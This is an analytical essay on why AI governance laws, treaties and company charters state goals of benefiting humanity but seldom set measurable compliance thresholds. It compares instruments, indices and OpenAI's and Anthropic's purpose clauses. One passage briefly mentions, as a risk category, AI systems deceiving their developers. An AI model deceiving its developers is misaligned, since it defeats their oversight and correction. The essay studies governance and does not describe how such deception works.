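# Why AI governance frameworks rarely set measurable compliance thresholds, and what "benefit to humanity" clauses leave out

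## What a measurable compliance threshold consists of

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, declarations, technical standards and company documents, here called instruments, with which states and firms try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most instruments contain a benefit clause, which commits a state or company to AI that benefits humanity, people or society, often under the word "human-centred". Few specify what officials should measure, what value counts as failure, or who must then do what. In *The Human Utility Factor*, Kandasamy (2026) compared thirty-two instruments and found that all of them included human oversight or human-centricity, but none included a quantity an auditor could use to check whether a system meets that commitment. The survey supports Kandasamy's own proposal for such a quantity, so the count is not disinterested.

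Suppose a law requires AI systems to "benefit people", and a regulator has to decide whether a system that ranks job applicants complies. Its maker shows that employers now fill vacancies in half the time. A group of older applicants shows that fewer of them reach an interview than before. Both claims are true, and the law gives the regulator no way to choose between them. It doesn't specify whether "people" means the employers or the applicants, or whether the regulator should look at hiring time, interviews, or wages a year later. It doesn't define how large a drop in interviews is too large, or what to compare it with. If the system fails, the law also doesn't specify whether the maker must change the software or the employer must stop using it, or what happens if neither does.

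### From a goal to a sanction

Seven links connect a goal to an enforceable duty, and a speed limit has all of them. The British figures below come from *Guidance on the Enforcement and Disposal of Speeding Offences (2025)*, which Hatton (2025) wrote for the National Police Chiefs' Council, and from the government page *Speeding penalties*.

| Link | What it settles | A 30 mph limit in the United Kingdom |
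|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the duty is for | Fewer deaths and injuries on the road |
| Indicator | The observable quantity that stands for the goal | The vehicle's speed on a type-approved device |
| Threshold | The value that separates acceptable from unacceptable | 30 mph |
| Trigger | What begins once someone crosses the threshold, and when | A course or a fixed penalty from 35 mph, a court summons from 50 mph |
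| Addressee | The person, firm or state that the duty binds | The driver, whom the recipient of the police notice must name within 28 days |
| Lever | What the addressee can change to get back into compliance | The pressure on the pedals |
| Sanction | What follows if the addressee does not comply | At least £100 and 3 penalty points; possible disqualification at 12 points within three years |

"Drive safely" states a goal and implies who must meet it, but doesn't specify how to tell whether they have. Montana's speed law had the same gap, since it required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" under the conditions. In March 1996 a patrol officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving his new Camaro at a steady 85 mph on a dry road with very little traffic. The officer thought 85 unreasonable but offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. When the judges pressed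 the attorney general for one, he said, "I cannot give you a number." About 190 officers each applied their own judgement. In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court held the speed clause void for vagueness. The statute listed factors to consider, such as traffic, brakes and visibility, but the legislature had not ranked or weighted them, so the list did not settle what speed was reasonable. Montana's interstates afterwards had a top speed of 75 mph, according to the Deseret News article *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn*.

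This case has limited scope, because the vagueness doctrine concerns criminal penalties and the court left Montana's laws on reckless and careless driving in place. Officials also routinely act on wording that contains no number. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the driverless cars of Waymo, a robotaxi company, from state freeways because they posed an "imminent hazard", as Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Kandasamy's claim that enforcement without a metric is impossible in principle is therefore too strong. But without a number, a company cannot know beforehand where the line lies, and two officials may draw it in different places.

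A rule fails in a different way when there is nobody to enforce it against. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. The rule and the breach were clear, but the police could ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation. Newsday (2025) quoted them as saying that their citation books "don't have a box for 'robot'". They called the company and hoped it would do some reprogramming, which was possible but which nobody had a duty to do.

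In California, an officer can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the manufacturer 72 hours to pass the notice on to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. The DMV then investigates and decides what the company must fix. If the company cannot fix it, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit, according to a statement in The Washington Times (2026).

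When the trigger for enforcement differs from the threshold, people adjust their behaviour to the trigger. British police publish the speeds at which they normally act, for the sake of consistency, and Hatton concedes that this has created a "pseudo speed limit", since many drivers understand that little will happen to them below 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. Without a trigger, even good measurements can fail to prompt action. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper on robots and the labour market, makes this point about its own domain, where visibility without accountability produces information but no action, and accountability without triggers produces responsibility but no timely response. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) uses three broader components, which are recognition of harms and benefit claims, tracking of outcomes, and recourse for the people affected. It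 separates them for a similar reason, because an instrument can have one without the others.

A compliance threshold also needs a lever, meaning a way for the regulated party to change what is measured. Speed limits easily meet this condition because drivers control their speed. A law that held each AI company to a ceiling on the national Gini coefficient would not. The coefficient measures income inequality on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all of it). Statisticians already publish it, and a legislature could pick a value for the ceiling. But hardly any single company can change the figure much, and the government controls the taxes and transfers that can, so the law would punish firms for something they cannot correct.

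The goal still matters after the legislature has chosen a number. Some British speed limits exist to smooth traffic and others to improve air quality. Whether a limit should exempt electric cars depends on which goal it serves, so the number alone can't settle the question.

AI rules can contain every part of a measurable threshold. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) describes a new California law with a 30-minute threshold. The fine can reach $10,000, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The indicator is a number of minutes, the addressee is the company, and the lever is whoever can move the car. Applying the law does not require deciding whether robotaxis benefit Californians.

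### Rules, standards and two kinds of threshold

Part of this matches an older legal distinction between rules and standards. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) distinguishes them by when their content is set. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge or official decides what a standard requires afterwards. A rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard would ban the release of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide later which substances count. The German road traffic code, *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2013), has both in one section. Drivers must go only as fast as lets them keep control of the vehicle, which is a standard, and no faster than 50 km/h in built-up areas even in the best conditions, which is a rule.

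Legal rules and standards differ by degree. Kaplow noted that if everyone knows courts will rely on a particular government study of hazardous substances, open wording works almost like a list. An AI law without numbers could become more specific in the same way once regulators publish guidance or decide enough cases. Which form is preferable depends partly on cost, the subject of Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A technical standard, by contrast, is a specification from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and it may contain rules, standards in the legal sense, or both.

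Legal rules use two kinds of numerical threshold, which discussions of AI law often fail to distinguish. A coverage threshold determines which systems or firms a duty applies to. An acceptance threshold determines whether a result is good enough or a risk low enough. One line of the German road traffic code uses both, limiting goods vehicles over 3.5 and up to 7.5 tonnes to 80 km/h outside built-up areas. The weight range determines which vehicles the limit applies to, and a vehicle doesn't break the rule by falling within it. Compliance depends on whether the vehicle stays at or below 80 km/h.

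The best-known number in AI law is a coverage threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a count of arithmetic steps. Developers of models above that threshold have extra duties, but the threshold does not measure whether a model is safe or beneficial. Similarly, the coding scheme in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists operations, parameters, a proxy for compute, and "other" as the possible metrics for a threshold, so every named option measures the size of a model.

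Acceptance thresholds exist where the conduct is physical and easy to time. The California DMV requires robotaxi companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes. The same regulations require a manufacturer to complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase before it can deploy a light vehicle commercially, which measures effort rather than results. The manufacturer must also submit a "safety case" demonstrating that the vehicle is safe, which is a qualitative standard.

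Most acceptance thresholds for software that ranks, advises or writes are only proposals. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) proposes giving each legal obligation a weight and a minimum score, and having automated judges continuously score a system's outputs against them. Existing technical standards on robustness and bias often lack precise numerical thresholds, according to Schiff's *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (2026). Many of their requirements are for processes, such as documenting data or consulting the people affected, and an organisation can follow these faithfully and still produce a bad outcome.

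AI governance frameworks rarely set measurable thresholds, but a shortage of indicators is not the main reason. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of adherence to AI ethics principles from 257 academic articles, and found that many lack guidance on where to set a meaningful threshold. About nine in ten of the measures concern fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. The rest are spread across seven principles, including beneficence, the one closest to a benefit clause. Agreement on indicators would not supply the thresholds either. *Position* (2026) proposes common AI risk metrics across countries but expressly leaves legal thresholds unharmonised.

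### When the number and the goal come apart

A threshold for a benefit needs a baseline to compare the claimed benefit against. Kandasamy's index of national income per head, adjusted for inequality and prices, sets each country's 2010 value at 1.0. A score of 1.1 therefore means that a country is doing better than in 2010, but not necessarily better than it would have done without AI.

Construct validity is the degree to which an indicator measures what it is named after. Speed measures safe driving only in part. The British government's road safety campaign, THINK!, counts speed as a factor in about one in four fatal collisions, and that figure includes drivers who were within the limit but too fast for the conditions. A legislature can address this by keeping a standard alongside the rule, as the German code does.

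Goodhart's law is the tendency of an indicator to lose its meaning once people are rewarded or punished by it. Drivers who learn where a speed camera is brake for it and accelerate afterwards, so its readings no longer show how fast they usually drive. Bank regulators faced a related problem. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) reports that fixed thresholds invited strategic behaviour, and therefore proposes thresholds for AI developers that move over time. Moving thresholds are harder to game but also harder to know in advance, and Montana's speed law was struck down for lack of notice.

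### Who can enforce what

The legal force of a clause about benefiting humanity depends on the kind of instrument it appears in. A statute binds everyone within its scope, and regulators and courts enforce it. Fines under the EU AI Act run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. A treaty, such as the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, binds states. Other parties to the treaty can press a state that breaks it, but a company usually has no obligations under it until a national legislature writes it into domestic law. Nobody can enforce a declaration, such as the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

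Technical standards start out voluntary, but Schiff points out that they can become compulsory in practice once a law refers to them. Even without such a law, a certifier can withhold a certificate or a customer can write the standard into a contract. According to Kandasamy, only the company's own review board enforces a company policy, such as the documents in which AI developers commit to testing for dangerous capabilities. A legislature can, however, make it a legal duty to follow a published policy. A company charter is the founding document that binds the directors. Some AI developers are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. Shareholders can sue over a charter under certain conditions, but the public mentioned in the benefit clause generally cannot.

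### Five positions on the missing numbers

People who have looked at benefit clauses and their missing thresholds disagree about whether there is a fault to repair, and if so where:

- Leave the wording open, because regulators and courts can then fit it to systems and harms that nobody foresaw.
- Treat the open wording as a shield, because it lets the states and companies that it should bind claim compliance whatever they do.
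- Put the numbers on hazards, because people can agree on what counts as a catastrophe or a dangerous capability more easily than on what counts as a benefit.
- Compute human benefit itself, by combining measures of welfare into one index and enforcing limits on it.
- Fix a narrower quantity, such as a payment owed or a number of jobs lost, and attach a duty to that.

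## What international and national AI texts say about human benefit

Most AI instruments put their benefit clause early, in a preamble, a first principle or an article stating their purpose. The duties and penalties come later and concern other matters, such as documentation, testing or banned uses. A regulator may be able to fine a company for missing records, but not for failing to benefit people. Instruments differ in how many of the steps connecting the goal of human benefit to a penalty they contain.

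### The OECD clause, link by link

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, adopted by ministers in May 2019 and revised in 2023 and 2024, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The G20 drew its own AI principles from it. The Recommendation's first principle asks stakeholders to handle AI responsibly and aim for "beneficial outcomes for people and the planet". The examples it gives include extending what people can do, bringing in underrepresented groups, narrowing economic, social and gender inequalities, and protecting nature.

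Some of these examples come close to an indicator, since statisticians already measure income inequality. But the examples can conflict. Software that doubles skilled engineers' productivity augments human capabilities but may also widen the pay gap between them and everyone else. The OECD did not rank the examples, just as Montana's speed law did not rank the factors it listed.

The OECD Recommendation oddly addresses its benefit clause to "stakeholders", which it defines as all organisations and individuals involved in AI systems or affected by them, directly or indirectly. A job applicant rejected by an algorithm is therefore a stakeholder, with the same duty to pursue beneficial outcomes as the company that built the algorithm. The principles on transparency and accountability apply to a narrower group, "AI actors", who play an active part in building or running a system. The Recommendation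 calls on AI actors to implement all five principles according to their roles, but it doesn't specify what a developer's role in reducing inequality would be.

The Recommendation is clearer about what governments should do. They should support workers whom AI displaces, through training, social protection and access to new jobs, and should aim for the benefits of AI to be "broadly and fairly shared". Governments control these policies, but the Recommendation does not specify the level of displacement at which they should begin to pay for retraining, or what distribution of the benefits would count as fair.

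In its Recommendation on AI, the OECD says governments should encourage internationally comparable indicators of AI research, development and deployment, and should gather evidence of progress in implementing the principles. Such indicators would show how much AI a country has and which policies it has adopted, but not whether its people are better off. A committee reviewed the Recommendation after five years with a similar focus, and concluded that governments were implementing it and that it was widely known and still relevant (OECD, 2024). The review also charted which opportunities and risks governments associate with advanced AI, which is evidence about their opinions. The next review is due by 2029, and later ones at least every ten years.

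The Recommendation is not enforceable, but parts of it have entered binding law. The OECD says that the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition of an AI system in their laws, frameworks or guidance. Legislators have copied this definition, which determines what a law covers, but they have not written the benefit clause into enforceable law to a similar extent.

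### Twelve instruments compared

The table applies the same test to twelve instruments. The columns from indicator to lever cover only the benefit wording, so numbers that a text uses for other purposes do not count. The enforcement entries follow Kandasamy, except those for the OECD and Uruguay.

| Instrument | Benefit wording | Indicator | Threshold | Trigger | Lever | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
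| OECD Recommendation (2019, revised 2024) | "beneficial outcomes for people and the planet" | Proposed, for AI activity and policy | None | None | Training, social protection | None |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | "the good of humanity" | Readiness and impact assessments | None | None | National policy | Reports by member states |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | "human prosperity" | None | None | None | National law | National implementing law |
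| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | "the world's greatest challenges" | None | None | None | Choice of projects | Reports to the OECD |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | "for the good of all" | None | None | None | None | None |
| Paris summit statement (2025) | "for People and the Planet" | None | None | None | None | None |
| EU AI Act (2024) | "human-centric and trustworthy" | None | None | None | Design of the system | Fines, for other duties |
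| US NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | "human centricity" | Left to the user | Left to the user | Left to the user | Risk controls | Voluntary |
| UK white paper (2023) | "pro-innovation" | None | None | None | Regulators' guidance | Existing sectoral regulators |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | "public interests" (in translation) | None | None | None | Design of the service | Filing and fines, for other duties |
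| Canada's directive on automated decisions (2019) | "efficient, accurate, consistent" decisions | Score on an impact questionnaire | Four levels, for coverage only | A higher level brings more duties | Design of the system | Binds federal agencies |
| Uruguay's law on platform work (2025) | "fair, decent and safe working conditions" | Pay and hours | Minimum pay, maximum hours | Pay or hours outside the limits | Pay rates, allocation of tasks | Binding law |

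UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, went furthest among the international bodies in planning for follow-up. Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts recommendation on ethics of AI* summarises the Recommendation's aim as making AI work for the good of humanity, individuals, societies and the environment, and preventing harm. The Recommendation also explicitly bans social scoring and mass surveillance. A ban works as an acceptance threshold of zero, so UNESCO did set limits, but they cover only two harms and are not binding.

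UNESCO (2021) has one policy chapter on the economy and labour and another on health and social well-being. To check progress, UNESCO offers a Readiness Assessment for countries and an Ethical Impact Assessment, and says that other international instruments lack such tools. The assessments are an opportunity to look for benefits and harms, but no result from either one obliges a government to act.

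The summit declarations are the least specific about benefit. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments affirmed that "for the good of all" AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. The statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 has its benefit clause in the title, "for People and the Planet". The G7's code of conduct is slightly more specific, because it calls on developers to prioritize systems that address climate change, global health and education, among other problems. A company can meet that request with a single project, regardless of what the rest of its business does.

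The benefit wording in Article 1 of the EU AI Act describes the kind of AI whose uptake the law should promote, not a result that people should experience. Fines apply to banned practices and to breaches of specific duties, such as those on risk management and human oversight. Kandasamy points out that a firm can meet all these duties while eliminating thousands of jobs, because the Act's employment rules concern the fairness of individual decisions, such as whom to hire. This is a fair description of the law's scope, but the omission would be a fault only if an AI law were the right place to protect employment levels. Governments also have labour, tax and welfare law for that.

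The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) deliberately left a threshold out of its framework. One of the framework's four functions is called "Measure", but the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Each organisation chooses its own measures and decides how much risk is too much, so two companies could follow the framework with equal care and reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

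Under Canada's directive, a federal agency answers a questionnaire about a planned system, and the resulting score places the system in one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, but an agency can deploy a system even at the highest level if it meets those duties. The score can look like an acceptance threshold, but it only determines how much scrutiny a system gets. There is no failing score, and the score doesn't measure whether the system has benefited anyone.

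### Texts that changed or lapsed

Any comparison of these texts dates quickly, especially in the United States. In January 2025, the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which bound federal agencies. *Between Niti and Nyaya* traces how the rules for the government's own systems changed. A 2024 federal memorandum required notice to the people affected, an opt-out, human review and a route of appeal. Its April 2025 replacement kept the appeal, human oversight and the inventories in which agencies list their systems, but dropped the notice and the opt-out. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act, which was among the few American laws to cover private companies broadly.

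Even a duty that remains in force may not give anyone a right to enforce it. North Carolina's framework for responsible use of AI directs state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but it expressly creates no enforceable right. The framework sets a goal, identifies who must act and provides a mechanism, but a resident who receives no notice cannot use it to compel the agency to provide one.

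*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, records a call by Robert Trager of the University of Oxford for standardised metrics like a car's time from 0 to 60 miles per hour. Buyers can use acceleration times to compare cars, but those times don't set a minimum that a car must meet. The report also lists a call for international "red lines" on unacceptable outcomes, which would be acceptance thresholds, and another to curb monitoring and reporting requirements because they burden developers. These last two requests are hard to satisfy together because someone has to monitor whether red lines are crossed.

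### Counting principles and scoring risks

Early surveys of AI guidelines counted how often each principle appeared. In 2019 Jobin, Ienca and Vayena reviewed 84 ethics guidelines and found that they converged on transparency, fairness, responsibility, privacy and the avoidance of harm. Beneficence, the duty to do good, appeared in 41 of the 84. The guidelines seldom defined it, and they disagreed about who should benefit. Some companies meant their customers, while other documents named society, humanity or all sentient creatures. A year later Fjeld and colleagues compared 36 documents and found fairness in all of them and the promotion of human values in 69%.

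These counts established that benefit was a common but poorly specified aspiration. They could not show whether anyone acted on it. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) synthesised nine later reviews, published between 2020 and 2024. Transparency and accountability were still the most common principles, and few of the reviews described mechanisms an organisation could put into practice.

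A newer approach is to score instruments by the risks they address. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a post of 15 April on the Effective Altruism Forum, scored 21 instruments against 29 kinds of risk. The scale runs from 0 to 3:

- 0 if the instrument doesn't mention the risk
- 1 if it only mentions it
- 2 if it has specific provisions
- 3 if audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body back those provisions

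The average over all 609 combinations was 0.64. Alignment and control, the group of risks that includes AI systems deceiving their developers, scored highest at 1.04. Human and societal risks scored 0.35, and economic and systemic risks scored lowest at 0.30. An average of 0.30 would result if three in ten instruments mentioned each risk in that group and the rest ignored it.

Franklin argues that governance follows the tools institutions already have. AI companies already run safety evaluations, so rules about them are easy to write. Job losses can also be measured, but responding to them would require labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to work together. This fits Rismani and colleagues' finding that many indicators exist without thresholds. If Franklin is right, institutions that can act on these measurements are scarce.

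The ranking is more reliable than the exact scores. Franklin chose the instruments partly for their relevance to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and documents about frontier models tend to cover control more than wages. The post also gives the AI developer Anthropic's safety policy an average of 2.3 on alignment and control, but says that no corporate instrument scored 3 on any individual risk. An ordinary average can't exceed 2 unless at least one score is 3. Unless the category figures are something other than averages, either some of the scores or the statement must be wrong.

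An instrument can earn a 3 without any acceptance threshold, because a vague duty with a penalty attached is enough. The low economic score therefore shows that the instruments neglect economic risks, but not how many of them set measurable limits. That number could be even lower than the score suggests.

CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* covers a larger collection of more than 950 documents. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and at MIT compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used the model they selected to classify the collection. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* has since passed 1,000 entries. Collections of this size reduce the problem of hand-picked instruments, although six documents provide little evidence that a classifier is reliable. These collections also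 sort documents by the risks and sectors they cover, and a document can cover a risk thoroughly without specifying how much of that risk is acceptable.

### What a country score of 35 means

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) rated 135 countries and jurisdictions, rather than individual documents, from 0 to 100 on evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. Researchers in each country answered a questionnaire about laws, policies, government programmes and civil society, and a separate team checked the answers. The project assessed 376 frameworks and collected 68,138 data points.

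The score gives equal weight to five dimensions, including "labour and skills" and "trust and safety". Within each dimension, AI policy counts for 60%, the work of civil society organisations for 10%, and "enabling conditions" for 30%. The data on enabling conditions come from existing datasets, such as those on the rule of law, device prices and the share of low-carbon energy.

The global average is about 35 out of 100. Norway leads with 75, and South Sudan is last with 4. Among the countries with prominent AI industries or policies, the United Kingdom scores 67, Japan 56, the United States 53, South Korea 48, China 44 and India 42. The index has no pass mark, and its weights make it hard to judge a country's AI policy from its total score. Kosovo scores 0 on AI policy but 19 overall, almost entirely because of its enabling conditions. New Zealand scores 30 on AI policy and 46 overall for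 the same reason.

Adams and colleagues also penalize abuses mildly. They found credible evidence that governments in 35 countries had used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks, such as biometric surveillance or social scoring, but they lower a country's score for this instead of failing it. The published scores for China and the Netherlands are each reduced by about 10%, and the Netherlands would rank first without the penalties. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a country engaged in serious violations may still score relatively well.

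The raw counts are more informative than the scores. Nearly every government has made some commitment to responsible AI, but about three quarters of the frameworks adopted during the study period are non-binding. The researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases where a country has a framework on a topic, and in 45% of such cases in the Global South. Even a training course counted as implementation, so the bar was low. Seventy countries had held courses or workshops, 28 had an independent oversight body, and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation, which makes those 22 the most likely to notice whether people have benefited.

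Labour is among the weakest areas. Seventy-two countries have frameworks on retraining workers for AI, but only 39 have any on protecting workers from its harms. Even the figure of 39 overstates the variety of what governments have done, because the researchers accepted EU-wide regulations, including the AI Act, as evidence of labour protection in each of the 21 member states they assessed. Those states make up more than half of the total. Repeated counting also affects the data on binding law. Between the first and second editions, the index recorded 76 cases in which protection on some topic became enforceable, and 51 of them come from the EU AI Act, which is counted once for each country and topic.

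Adams and colleagues found that only two topics were consistent priorities in every region: safety and security, and transparency. They conclude that governments agree more easily on how to govern AI than on what that governance is for. The index likewise measures whether governments have built institutions that could protect people. It does not assess individual AI systems, companies' conduct, or changes in people's income, health or free time.

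### The survey of thirty-two instruments

Kandasamy makes the broadest claim about missing thresholds, based on a table that grades 32 instruments on legal force, risk classification, how fully they specify human oversight, and enforcement. The table has no column for a further criterion, substantive coverage of job displacement across the economy, because it was "uniformly absent". None of the instruments defines a threshold, a monitoring duty or an enforcement mechanism tied to the stability of the labour market as a whole.

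That finding is plausible, but it concerns only limits on total job losses and similar economy-wide effects. The table includes Canada's impact score, Colorado's penalty of up to $20,000 per violation and a benchmark that sorts AI models into five safety grades. The survey therefore does not prove that AI governance contains no measurable thresholds.

The list also makes unanimity easy to achieve. It includes the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, the reports of an advocacy organisation, and Constitutional AI, a method for training language models. An open letter cannot set an enforceable threshold. Constitutional AI fits poorly in a group said to share a commitment to human oversight, since it replaces part of the human feedback with feedback from a model. The table lists the Bletchley Declaration and the Paris statement under civil society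 and academic work, although governments issued both.

Only a few of the 32 entries could have legally bound anyone when the paper appeared in July 2026. The EU AI Act and China's measures bind companies, the Council of Europe's convention binds states that ratify it, and Canada's directive binds federal agencies. By then Colorado had replaced the listed version of its law, the American executive order had been void for eighteen months, and Brazil's entry was still a bill. The remaining 25 are voluntary frameworks, declarations, company policies and similar texts, which set no enforceable limit on job losses because they set no enforceable limits at all. A survey of only the binding texts would have covered fewer documents but tested the paper's claim more strictly.

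Kandasamy also understates how much the instruments contain on labour. According to the paper, those that deal with it at all either classify hiring software as high-risk or express a general hope that AI will benefit humanity. But the OECD Recommendation has a passage on displaced workers, and UNESCO's has a chapter on labour. Neither contains a threshold, so the paper is still right on that narrower point.

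Outsiders cannot easily check the grading. The paper refers to a companion review for the analysis of each instrument, but its reference list credits that review to an anonymous author and marks its identifier as still "to be inserted". Readers can compare individual entries with the original texts, but they cannot see how Kandasamy decided that one instrument's treatment of oversight was "medium" and another's "low".

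The list of instruments leaves out labour law, which matters because Adams and colleagues found numerical limits there when compiling their index. Uruguay's 2025 law on digital platforms sets minimum pay and maximum working time for people whose tasks an app assigns. Platforms must also disclose how they automatically monitor workers, and workers can demand a written explanation of any automated decision, including dismissal, that affects their working conditions. A labour inspector could check pay and hours, and a platform that broke either limit could correct it. But these limits would not stop a delivery platform from replacing its riders with robots, which is the kind of loss Kandasamy wants governments to measure.

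## What company "benefit to humanity" clauses require and omit

OpenAI and Anthropic both have benefit to humanity as their legal purpose. A legal purpose binds a company's directors, so these clauses have more force than a summit declaration. How much they constrain the directors depends on the wording, on the law of Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, and on who judges whether humanity has benefited.

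### OpenAI's changing mission

The best-known statement of OpenAI's mission is the 2018 OpenAI Charter, a set of published principles rather than a company charter in the legal sense. In it, OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", and defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Taken literally, the mission provides no test for the chatbots and coding tools that OpenAI sells before it reaches AGI.

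The Charter also contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, and the person owed that duty can normally sue over a breach. The Charter gives nobody a way to sue on humanity's behalf.

The Charter's only number appears in OpenAI's commitment to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." The commitment specifies a condition, who must act and what they must do, which is more than most benefit clauses do. But the threshold measures a rival's progress, not whether anyone benefits. OpenAI would also have to estimate the chance itself and decide whether the rival shares the right values, and it would face no penalty for deciding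 that the condition had not been met.

OpenAI issued new principles in April 2026. According to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, they are vaguer than the 2018 ones because OpenAI replaced many of its own commitments with suggestions for the whole industry.

As a nonprofit, OpenAI must also describe its mission in its annual tax return. The wording has some legal weight because the US tax authority can use it to judge whether OpenAI still deserves its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the returns for 2016 to 2024.

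| Tax year | Change in the mission wording |
|---|---|
| 2016 | First version: advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit "humanity as a whole", and spread AI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" |
| 2018 | OpenAI drops a passage about openly sharing its plans and capabilities |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
| 2021 | "Most likely to benefit" becomes "benefits", and OpenAI now aims to build and deploy safe AI itself |
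| 2022 | OpenAI adds the word "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | One sentence remains: to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

Most of the public reaction to the 2024 version of OpenAI's mission statement concerned the missing word "safely". OpenAI had added the word only in 2022, although older versions did mention "safe" AI. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) incorrectly reported that "safely" had been in every earlier return. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the deletion, said it would now be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety. OpenAI says it changed its words and approach to serve the same goal of benefiting humanity.

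In the same edit, OpenAI removed a phrase that was more useful for measuring benefit. Every version up to 2023 included the aim of distributing AI's benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible. That phrase set no threshold, but it ruled out counting large gains for a few as success, and economists have standard ways to measure how evenly something is spread. The word "all" may be meant to serve the same purpose, but it is less clear. The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025), a group of advisers that OpenAI convened, heard from institutions representing more than 7 million Americans. It reported enthusiasm for the mission, and also questions about how to carry it out when "all" too often means "some".

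### Anthropic's purpose clause

Anthropic is not a nonprofit and files no such returns, but Delaware keeps its certificates of incorporation. Willison (2026) compared copies that the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state. In the earliest, from 2021, Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later one up to 2024 replaces that phrase with "for the long term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, uses the later wording almost unchanged.

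The 2021 wording named three areas in which people should be better off, but gave no period. The current wording replaces those areas with "long-term", which has no date attached. A director can therefore defend a loss today by pointing to gains decades away, which nobody can check while that director is in office.

The two companies' clauses also set different kinds of purpose. OpenAI's is to achieve a result, that AGI benefits everyone, which no single company can ensure. Anthropic's is to develop AI responsibly for the sake of a result. Responsible development is easier to control and inspect, since a critic could, for example, examine how carefully Anthropic tests its models. But if Anthropic developed its models with great care and still left most people worse off, it would be arguable whether it had failed in its purpose.

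### What Delaware requires of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a type of for-profit company. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC to name one or more "specific public benefits" in its certificate of incorporation. It defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on one or more categories of persons, entities, communities or interests, other than stockholders as such. Supporting the schools in one town could qualify. Both AI companies instead chose humanity, the widest category available and the hardest to check.

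The directors must balance three things:

- the stockholders' financial interests
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects
- the public benefit named in the certificate

The legislature did not say how to weigh the three interests directors must balance, and it made the balancing duty easy to satisfy. A director's decision passes if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", so it fails on substance only if no sensible person would approve it. Directors also owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to strike the balance has not acted in bad faith or disloyally. This matters because Delaware lets companies shield directors from personal damages for many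 faults, but not for those two.

The Delaware Code comes closest to a measurable threshold in its reporting duty. At least every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement that includes the board's objectives for promoting the public benefit and the interests of those affected, the standards the board has adopted to measure progress, objective facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. A company that followed this conscientiously would have to define benefit to humanity and choose indicators for it.

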